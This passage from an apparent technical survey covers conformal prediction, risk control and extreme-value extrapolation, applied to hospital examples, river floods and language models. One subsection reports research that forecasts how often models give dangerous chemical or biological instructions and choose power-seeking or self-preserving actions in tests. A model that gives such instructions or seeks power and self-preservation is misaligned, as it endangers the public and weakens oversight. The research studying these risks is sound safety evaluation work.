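Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren call this selection-conditional coverage. Mondrian conformal prediction already guarantees it if the hospital fixes its selection rule before calibration and the rule depends only on the patient's own record. For example, the rule could assign a discharge planner to every patient with a predicted stay of more than ten days.

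Many rules compare patients with one another. For example, the hospital may have only ten planners and assign them to the ten patients with the longest predicted stays among 100 new arrivals. Each patient's selection then depends on the other 99. Jin and Ren again use swaps. To calibrate for one of the ten selected patients, the hospital keeps each calibration patient who would have been selected in that patient's place. Here, these are the ones whose predicted stay is longer than the eleventh longest among the new arrivals. The selected patient is exchangeable with them, so the rank argument applies within this smaller group.

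The doctor's rule is harder to handle because the prediction sets, and therefore the selection, depend on the calibration patients. Swapping a calibration patient with the new patient may change the threshold, and therefore which patients get a single diagnosis. The new patient's diagnosis, which is still unknown, would also affect the threshold, so the method has to repeat the check for each candidate diagnosis.

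A strict selection rule leaves few calibration patients. At α = 0.1, if fewer than nine qualify, the selected patient's set must contain every possible answer. The hospital must also be able to apply the rule to calibration patients exactly as it does to new ones. If doctors consult the prediction sets only for patients who worry them, the hospital would need to know which calibration patients would have worried the same doctors before anyone knew their diagnoses.

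## Rare and severe errors

A doctor who checks every list of diagnoses may accept a 10% miss rate, but a system whose misses can kill needs a far smaller one. Split conformal prediction, however, gives a finite threshold only if

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

An error rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 exchangeable calibration examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single unusual example determines it. The miss rate is then at most one in a million on average over calibration sets, but about 14% of calibration sets give a predictor that misses more than two in a million.

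Testing a finished system takes even more data. If a system fails with probability p on each of N independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

| Error rate | Smallest calibration set for a finite threshold | Trials without a failure for 95% confidence | Misses a day at ten million uses |
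|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 10 |

A service with ten million uses a day collects a million inputs in less than three hours, but calibration also requires the true answers. If an expert needs five minutes to determine each answer, a million examples take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. The examples must also still be exchangeable with the inputs the service receives once the labeling is finished.

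### The argument about life-critical software

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

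Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate how long it would take to confirm a similar figure by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before they could expect one failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

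One shortcut is to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from debugging. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence implies. More testing cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter, because if joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing would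 probably show none.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe after a test without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give the system an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who gives the system an even chance of surviving a million hours after testing it for only 1,000 must already have believed this before the test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, yet states that such tests can hardly demonstrate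 ultra-high reliability.

One advantage of conformal prediction over the aircraft engineers' tests is that the user does not have to show that the model rarely fails, and can instead enlarge the prediction sets until they rarely exclude the true outcome. But without assumptions about the data, the user still needs as many examples as the formula requires to find out how large the sets must be.

### Conformal risk control

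Even a very low error rate treats all misses alike. A list that omits bronchitis and a list that omits a pulmonary embolism each count as one miss, although only the second is likely to cost the patient's life. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the count of misses with a loss, a number that the user assigns to each error according to how bad it is. The method needs a parameter λ that makes the prediction sets larger as it increases. It then has four steps:

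1. Choose a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never increases when λ does.
2. For each value of λ, compute R(λ), the average loss over the n calibration examples.
3. Take the smallest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.
4. Use this λ for new inputs.

Here α is the highest average loss that the user accepts, which need not be a share of cases. The result is

E[loss on the new case] ≤ α.

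The method also assumes that the loss at the highest λ is at most α for every case. This is true for the hospital if the list at the highest λ includes all eight diagnoses and a complete list has zero loss.

The left side of the rule in step 3 is the sum of the calibration losses plus B, divided by n + 1, so the method treats the new patient's loss as the worst possible. Someone who already knew how the new patient's loss depends on λ could average over all n + 1 patients and choose the smallest λ at which the average is at most α. This choice would not depend on the order of the patients, and by exchangeability the new patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The new patient's expected loss at that λ is therefore the average, which is at most α. The hospital doesn't know the new patient's loss and uses B instead, so its λ is the same or higher. Since a higher λ never increases the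 loss, the bound still holds.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction. With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the rule allows one calibration miss, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so the threshold is again 3.8 days.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut. Their model gave each pixel a probability of belonging to the polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the prediction set left out. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10% and tested on 781 others. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. An average near 10% could mean that the sets left out a tenth of every polyp, in which case a doctor would probably still find the polyps, or that they missed one polyp in ten completely.

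In another test, the loss measured how far the prediction set was from the true class in a hierarchy of image labels. If the true class is a breed of dog, a set of other dog breeds counts as a smaller error than a set of vehicles. With a limit of 0.05, the average loss was 0.0499.

### When the worst loss is very large

Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to a missed minor diagnosis and 100 to a missed life-threatening one, and accepts an average loss of 0.1 per patient. With 1,000 calibration patients, the sum of their losses plus B must be at most 0.1 × 1,001 = 100.1. B, the allowance for the new patient, is 100, so the calibration losses can total at most 0.1. Even one minor miss would exceed this, so the lists must contain the true diagnosis of every calibration patient.

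With 10,000 calibration patients, the limit on the sum is 1,000.1. Subtracting 100 leaves the hospital 900.1, enough for eight life-threatening misses and 100 minor ones.

| Worst loss B | Smallest calibration set that can satisfy the rule | Loss allowed among 10,000 calibration patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 999.1 |
| 100 | 999 | 900.1 |
| 1,000 | 9,999 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,999,999 | None, so every set contains every answer |

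*The permitted average loss is α = 0.1.*

In general, the rule needs at least B/α − 1 calibration patients, which is the limit on α in another form. The hospital's average loss would be 0.1 if one patient in 10,000 suffered a loss of 1,000 and the rest suffered none, so the hospital needs as many calibration patients as it would for an error rate of one in 10,000. For losses between 0 and 1, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* similarly assumes that α is above 1/(n + 1).

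The hospital could reduce the requirement by assigning a smaller loss to a death, but the guarantee would then apply to a quantity that understates the harm. Other losses, such as the damage from a flood, may have no obvious maximum. If a loss can exceed the B the user entered, the guarantee no longer holds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to set several limits at once. The hospital could require that at most 10% of lists miss any diagnosis and at most 0.1% miss a life-threatening one. It would apply the rule separately to each limit and use the highest resulting λ. The hospital then doesn't have to decide how many minor misses are as bad as a death. The stricter limit still needs at least 999 calibration patients. If a life-threatening condition affects fewer than one in 1,000 patients, the hospital could also meet that limit for the condition without ever listing it.

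A large B also makes the guarantee more sensitive to changes in the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the extra loss after a shift by a quantity proportional to B. Suppose the worst loss is 1,000, and one new patient in 1,000 has a disease that did not exist during calibration and always leads to this loss. The average loss then rises by about 1, ten times the permitted level, although coverage falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

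### Losses that can rise with the size of the set

The proof fails if a larger set can have a higher loss. This could happen if the hospital also counted the harm from unnecessary tests, because longer lists tend to lead to more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user sets.

One repair is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any higher one. The new loss cannot rise with λ, so the guarantee holds again, but the method is useful only if the original loss rarely rises. If listing all eight diagnoses causes a loss of 0.5 through unnecessary tests, the new loss is never below 0.5, and the hospital cannot meet any lower limit.

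The user can apply the same correction to the average loss instead of to each patient's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that the resulting risk estimate is never higher than the one from correcting each patient's loss. However, the rule that uses this estimate compares it directly with α, without the allowance for the new case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove its guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data.

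*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) divides the original proof into two parts. The first shows that if the loss never rises as λ increases, the choice of λ is stable, which roughly means that leaving out one example does not make the choice riskier. The second shows that stability is enough to control the expected loss. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee if stability can be proved another way. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses a related difficulty for systems that take actions, where λ regulates how the system chooses its actions and the expected loss need not fall as λ rises.

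### From average losses to the worst ones

The guarantee of conformal risk control averages over possible calibration sets, as marginal coverage does. Two methods from 2021, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test, are designed to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the expected loss of the particular predictor the hospital has is at most α.

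This takes more data, especially when the worst loss is large. Suppose again that the worst loss is 100 and the permitted average is 0.1. An average of 0.1 could come from a loss of 100 for one patient in 1,000 and none for the rest. To be 90% sure that severe losses are rarer than this, the hospital needs at least 2,302 calibration patients with no loss, compared with 999 for conformal risk control. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that uses only the range of the losses, it would need about 1.15 million.

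Neither kind of guarantee limits how the losses are spread. Two hospitals might both assign a loss of 1 to a minor miss and 100 to a life-threatening one.

| Among 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Minor misses | 90 | 60 |
| Life-threatening misses | 10 | 40 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss | 1.09 | 4.06 |
| 95th percentile of the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss among the worst 5% | 20.8 | 80.2 |

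Coverage is the same in both hospitals, but the average loss differs by a factor of almost four. The 95th percentile of the loss also does not distinguish them, because it depends only on how many patients have a loss above a given level, not on how large those losses are.

The existing method can easily control a percentile of the loss. To ensure that the loss exceeds 10 for at most 5% of patients, the hospital defines a new loss that is 1 when the original exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, and limits its average to 0.05. The new loss has a maximum of 1, so 19 calibration patients can be enough even if the original loss has no maximum. But the guarantee doesn't limit how far above 10 the original loss can go.

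The average loss among the worst cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, does measure this. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Jake Snell and colleagues with a 2022 method that controls it, along with other measures based on percentiles, with high probability over the calibration set. They leave open whether conformal risk control can do the same on average over calibration sets. If losses are never negative, the average over the worst 5% cannot be more than 20 times the overall average. Limiting the overall average to α/20 therefore keeps the average over the worst 5% at or below α, but this crude method needs about 20 times as many calibration examples. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) studies the tail of the loss from language model outputs.

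### Extrapolating beyond the largest score

All these methods need either enough examples of severe errors or enough examples without one. An alternative is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to plan for floods rarer than any on record. It assumes that the tail of a distribution has a regular shape, estimates that shape from the largest observations, and extends it beyond them.

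Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, apply this to the calibration scores. They choose a high level u, such as the score that 5% of the calibration examples exceed, and approximate the probability that a score S exceeds a still higher value y by

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ describes how far scores above u typically exceed it, and the shape ξ describes how quickly very high scores become rarer. If ξ is positive, extreme scores are relatively common. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit. Under mild conditions, the approximation becomes exact as u approaches the upper end of the score distribution.

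Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration patients and wants an interval for the length of stay that misses only one patient in 10,000. Split conformal prediction would return every possible stay. If 50 of the errors are above u = 5 days, and the hospital estimates σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2, the extrapolated threshold is

5 + (2/0.2) × ((0.05/0.0001)^0.2 − 1) ≈ 29.7 days.

The threshold depends strongly on ξ. With the same σ, it is 17.4 days for ξ = 0 and 41.3 days for ξ = 0.3. An estimate of ξ from 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.17, so these two values are hard to distinguish.

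Pasche and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for the threshold and use its upper end instead of the estimate itself. To miss at most one patient in 10,000, they would estimate the score that one in 20,000 exceeds, and use a confidence interval that has a one in 20,000 probability of being wrong. They would then miss a patient only if the interval is wrong or the new score exceeds the true threshold, and the probability that either happens is at most one in 10,000. This argument is exact if the interval has its stated coverage, which depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

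Pasche and colleagues tested several versions of the extrapolation method in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and error rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Without a confidence interval, extrapolation gave too little coverage when the calibration set was small and the error rate very low. The most cautious version, which uses a profile-likelihood confidence interval, reached its average coverage target in every setting where the underlying quantile predictions were exact. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in one setting, with 10,000 calibration examples and an error rate of one in 100,000. Calculating the profile-likelihood interval was numerically unstable in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 examples at the lowest error rate, and they recommend another kind of confidence interval for such cases. At less extreme error rates, and when extreme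 errors were rarer, the method often gave wider prediction intervals than necessary.

They also predicted the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, which has flooded the city several times. They trained their models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the following ten years and tested them on the next 38. Because the river's behaviour changes with the seasons, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year. For an error rate of one in 10,000, ordinary conformal prediction would need 9,999 days of calibration data, or about 27 years. With only ten years available, its intervals were infinite. The extrapolated intervals were finite and covered at least the target share of days at all the high confidence levels tested, whichever model they were based on.

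At the highest level, however, this is a weak test. A method with exactly the right error rate would miss only 1.4 days in 38 years on average, and one with twice the permitted error rate would still have about a 23% chance of missing at most one. Pasche and colleagues also excluded all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift, but an engineer who had calibrated the intervals in the 1990s could not have excluded those later years.

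The method gives up the distribution-free guarantee. Pasche and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because no finite sample can bound a quantile beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

Extrapolation makes sense for a river because a flood is more of what gauges measure every day. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks this continuity. An engineer can test a bridge under more weight than it will carry in use, but software failures come from particular combinations of events, so there may be no single stress to increase.

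A language model's answers to the same request vary randomly, so a model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to define a continuous quantity for each query, the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query would probably record only refusals, while the elicitation probabilities show how likely the riskiest queries are to succeed.

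The forecast assumes that −log(−log p), where p is a query's elicitation probability, has a tail of the Gumbel type, one of the three standard forms in extreme value theory. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast exponent is therefore −2.67 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of about 0.2%, and −1.78 for 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

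They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, so a developer who relied on it as an upper limit would be wrong that often. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

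Low probabilities for individual queries can add up to a high risk. If users send 500,000 queries and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is above 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, again more accurately than with the simpler method.

They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the test set has raised the probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

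*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts a similar quantity, the probability that the worst of a set of new queries exceeds a given level of risk. It uses 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, with 30% of the data for estimation and 70% for checking the forecasts. The forecasts were reliable, but the set used to check them was only about 2.3 times the size of the set used for estimation.

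Jones and colleagues extrapolate much further, by up to three orders of magnitude, but a service with ten million uses a day would exceed a test set of 1,000 queries by four orders of magnitude on its first day. They give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, and ten queries may be too few to reveal the true shape of the tail. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. People trying to misuse a model may change their requests after each refusal, and Jones and colleagues have not tested how accurate the forecasts are in that case.

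## Language models: sets of answers and abstention

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, just as the hospital's classifier does to each diagnosis. Split conformal prediction therefore works unchanged. Kumar and colleagues applied it this way in 2023 and found that coverage was often too low when the calibration and test questions came from different distributions.

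### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured this loss for 16 open models from 2023 and early 2024. The models came from nine families and included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The test used a version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 17 subjects and six options per question. For each model, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models the median pair was below it too.

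The low medians are weak evidence of a problem, because even without a shift, nearly half of the pairs would fall below 90% by chance. A subject has about 590 questions on average, so measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. Chance does not explain the pairs that fell far below 90%.

Lin and colleagues' repair adapts the weights used for covariate shift. A density ratio can't be estimated directly over raw text, so they first convert each question into 384 numbers with an embedding model, a network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They then estimate the weights with a classifier in the usual way, using a batch of questions from the new subject, without their answers. With so many dimensions, a new question's weight can be so large that its set must contain every option. They therefore replace that weight with the largest weight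 in the calibration set, which also gives all questions in the new subject the same threshold.

The method raised median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. Part of the gain may come from the replacement weight, which makes the method more cautious even if the other weights are useless. If the effective size of the calibration set is 400, the replacement can take up to 4.8% of the total weight, in which case the threshold must cover 94.5% of the weighted calibration scores instead of about 90%. Lin and colleagues argue that their correction is targeted, because coverage rose most in the pairs where it had been lowest. But enlarging all sets would probably produce the same pattern, since coverage that is already close to 100% can hardly rise.

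After a shift, the method guarantees coverage of only 90% minus a weighted average of distances between distributions, as in the bound of Barber and colleagues. The user cannot calculate that average without answers from the new subject.

### Answers in free text

A free-text question has no list of options. The number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so nobody can compute a score for each one, and many different wordings can be correct. Methods for free text therefore build the prediction set from answers that the model has actually produced, and they change the meaning of coverage:

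P(at least one answer in C(X) is acceptable) ≥ 1 − α

Quach and colleagues introduced the best-known method, conformal language modeling, in 2023. It builds a set in three steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence in the whole set is high enough, and otherwise draw another answer.

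Each step has a threshold, and the user calibrates the thresholds together on questions with known answers. With high probability over the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions then get a set with at least one acceptable answer. The set may also contain any number of wrong answers, and the user can't tell from the guarantee which answers are acceptable.

An answer is acceptable if a chosen judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, finds that it matches the reference answer. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires an exact match, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that rates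 how similar two sentences are, and accepts an answer if the rating is high enough. Such a judge might accept an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not".

The guarantee applies to the judge's verdicts. Suppose that for 5% of questions, every answer the judge accepts is wrong. Sets with 90% coverage according to the judge then contain a correct answer for only 85% of questions.

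### When the model never produces a correct answer

Suppose a hospital draws 20 answers to each question from a language model, and for 25% of the questions none of them is correct. Even if every set contained all 20 answers, coverage would be only 75%, so no thresholds in conformal language modeling would reach a 90% target. Drawing more answers helps only if the model sometimes gets these questions right.

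Noorani and colleagues add one more entry that a set can contain, "everything else", which stands for all answers the model hasn't produced. A set with this entry is certain to cover the correct answer but is almost useless, so their method tries to include it as rarely as possible. To decide when it is needed, they estimate the probability of unseen answers with the Good–Turing estimator, a classical method that counts how many answers have appeared exactly once:

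estimated probability of unseen answers = (number of answers seen once) / (number of draws)

Suppose ten draws give "42" six times, "40" twice, and "38" and "44" once each. Two answers have appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next draw gives a new answer is 2/10, or 20%. Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more draw would reduce this probability: twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of draws. Here that is 2 × 1/10², or 2 percentage points. The method keeps drawing while the expected reduction is large enough to justify another draw, so it uses more draws on questions where they are likely to produce new answers.

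An answer that the model has produced gets a score of one minus its estimated probability, which is at most 1. "Everything else" gets two minus the estimated probability of unseen answers, which is at least 1 and is 1.8 in the example. The prediction set therefore includes "everything else" only if the ordinary split conformal threshold is above 1. As the threshold rises, this happens first for the questions with the most scattered answers. If the model never produced the correct answer to a calibration question, that question gets the score of "everything else". The rank argument applies to these scores, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the probability estimates are poor.

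Poor estimates can still make the sets useless. The Good–Turing estimate is about what the model would say next, which may have little to do with the truth. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated probability of unseen answers is zero, and "everything else" has the highest possible score, 2. If the target is 95% and this happens for clearly more than 5% of calibration questions, the threshold is 2 and every set contains "everything else".

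Noorani and colleagues compared their method with conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, giving each method the same average number of draws. They ran the comparison on Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, and Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023.

| Task | Model | Coverage target | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes from drawing commands | Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
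| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

*Share of prediction sets that contain "everything else".*

Conformal language modeling and the new method both had coverage within about 2 percentage points of the target. The comparison favours the new method, because the two older ones were not designed to use "everything else" and Noorani and colleagues had to add it. The tests were also small, with 125 to 150 calibration questions per task. On the mathematics questions, the 16% share had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random splits of the data.

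Li and colleagues keep the sets to answers the model has produced and instead calculate which targets are possible. If m of the n calibration questions have no acceptable answer among the draws, the rule of conformal risk control can be met only if

α ≥ (m + 1)/(n + 1).

With 2,000 calibration questions and 300 failures, the lowest possible error rate is (300 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), or about 15%. Li and colleagues leave out the 1 in the numerator, which makes little difference with so many questions. For any α above this rate, their method keeps the answers whose confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. The confidence depends on the model's uncertainty about the words it generated and on how well each answer agrees with the other sampled answers.

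The floor is estimated from calibration questions, which weakens the guarantee. Conformal risk control assumes that the largest possible set always meets the limit, which is not true if the model may fail to produce an acceptable answer. Suppose the model fails on 11% of all questions, so no method restricted to its answers can achieve a 10% error rate. The chance of finding so few failures that 10% seems possible is about one in three with 100 calibration questions, and about 7% with 2,000. A user who relies on the estimated floor should therefore choose a target comfortably above it.

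Li and colleagues tested five open models, from Vicuna 13B (2023) to Qwen3 14B (2025), on six collections of 4,000 questions each, including medical and financial ones. They drew 20 answers to each question and used half of the questions for calibration. Coverage stayed close to the target coverage or exceeded it when the target error rate was above the floor, and usually fell short when the target error rate was below the floor. Drawing more answers lowered the floor, though each additional draw helped less, and using a stricter judge raised it. The leading models of 2026 would probably have a lower floor on the same questions, but the floor has to be calculated separately for each combination of model and judge.

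### Coverage for easy and hard questions

The guarantees for free text are still averages over questions, so coverage can be too low for hard ones. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, address this with the weighting functions of Gibbs and colleagues. A second model, the verifier, gives each sampled answer a score, and lower scores are better. For each calibration question, the method takes the lowest score among the correct answers. It then uses quantile regression on these scores to fit a threshold that depends on a question's estimated difficulty. On the mathematics questions, the difficulty estimate is the average verifier score of the five sampled answers.

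In a test with Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, Ye and colleagues divided the mathematics questions into five equal groups by estimated difficulty.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all questions | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.4 |
| Threshold that depends on difficulty | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with shortened sets | 90.2% | 86.4% | 1.5 |
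| Only the top-ranked answer | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

The variable threshold is much better than a single one. But for this combination of model, verifier and task, returning only the top-ranked answer to every question gave higher coverage, equally good coverage in the worst group and smaller sets. The verifier evidently ranks answers to the same question well, but its scores are hard to compare between questions. A single threshold therefore keeps nearly all the answers to most questions and rejects every answer to some of the hard ones. The variable threshold corrects this problem, while the simpler rule avoids it by comparing only answers to the same question.

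TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions, was harder for the same model. With a target of 80%, the variable threshold raised coverage in the worse of two groups from 65% to 76%, and average coverage was 79.6%. Shortening the sets by dropping every answer drawn after the best-scoring one lowered average coverage to 76.2%, because some of the dropped answers were correct. The proof applies only to the complete sets.

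The groups in these tests come from the same difficulty estimates that determine the threshold, so the results don't show whether coverage is adequate for other groups, such as questions on a rare topic. A better threshold also can't help when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct.

Ye and colleagues also propose a version with a guarantee for the particular calibration set used. With probability 1 − δ, it limits the average miss rate, but not the miss rate on hard questions. In their simulations they set δ to 0.9, so the guarantee needed to hold for only one calibration set in ten.

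### Asking a person

A system can use the size of its prediction set to decide when to ask for help. Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several actions as options in a multiple-choice question, and conformal prediction selects a set of them. The robot acts alone if the set contains one action, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

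The set is guaranteed to contain a correct action for at least a share 1 − α of instructions. When the robot acts alone and does the wrong thing, the set did not contain a correct action, so this happens for at most a share α of all instructions. The error rate among the actions it takes alone can be higher. If the robot acts alone on 40% of instructions and α is 0.1, up to 25% of those actions could be wrong. Similarly, the doctor who acts at once on every list with a single diagnosis can be wrong on more than a share α of those lists.

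Several models can also answer a question together. The user can combine their probabilities for each option with a fixed rule such as averaging, calibrate on the combined probabilities, and refer the question to a person when the prediction set contains more than one option. Hu and Su found that reading other agents' answers can lower coverage, so the models must exchange answers during calibration exactly as they do in use.

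### Abstaining from an answer

Some systems give a single answer if they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. The error rate of such a system can mean the share of its answers that are wrong or the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. If it answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of those 400 wrong, the first rate is 20% and the second is 8%.

| Rate | Value in the example | Method that controls it |
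|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 8% | Yadkori and colleagues |
| Wrong answers as a share of the answers given | 20% | Dong and Shinnou |
| Answers given as a share of all questions | 40% | Xu and colleagues, who also estimate how many of the answers are correct |

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed conformal abstention, a method based on conformal risk control. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. A stricter confidence threshold never increases this loss, and a system that always abstains has a loss of 0. The method can therefore meet any limit on expected loss that is at least 1/(n + 1), even if the confidence values are uninformative.

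Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that users can see whether the system has answered, so they need to know how often its answers are correct. Limiting wrong answers to 10% of all questions would allow the system in the example, although one in five of its answers is wrong. It would even allow a system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets all of them wrong.

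The error rate among the answers given is harder to control because it can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, which happens if a model is wrong most often when it is most confident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) therefore choose a list of possible thresholds in advance and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate for each. They use the least strict threshold whose limit is acceptable. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

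Suppose that 300 calibration answers pass one of these thresholds and 20 of them (6.7%) are wrong. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below 10%. But if the user compares 50 thresholds, the upper limit on each one's error rate needs 99.9% confidence for all 50 limits to hold together with 95% confidence. The upper limit for this threshold then rises to about 12%, so it no longer meets a 10% target.

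Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes this correction, but their printed algorithm omits it. The algorithm also takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration data instead of fixing them in advance, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm as printed. Dong and Shinnou report that their method controlled the error rate for seven language models, on both multiple-choice and free-text questions.

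Xu and colleagues let the user choose the share of questions, 1 − α, that the system answers. An ordinary conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty ensures that the system answers that share or slightly more. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of those answers that are correct. If the model is right on 50% of all questions, answers 60% of them and keeps 85% of its correct answers, then 0.85 × 0.5/0.6, or about 71%, of the answers given are correct.

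They present this as a finite-sample guarantee, but the proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 200 calibration questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and an error of that size would shift the 71% result by about 5 points. When they tested the bound with Gemma 3 4B, a model from 2025, the share of correct answers was above the bound at a wide range of thresholds.

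How many correct answers the system keeps depends on the uncertainty score. Xu and colleagues improve the score by measuring how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of a question. Their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared across six data sets, but an average of 25% of the answers the system chose to give were still wrong.

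## Language models: filtering false claims from long answers

A biography written by a language model may contain twenty factual claims, and a set of several such biographies would be tedious to read even if one of them were free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from a single answer and remove the claims that are most likely to be false. Their method, claim filtering, has five steps:

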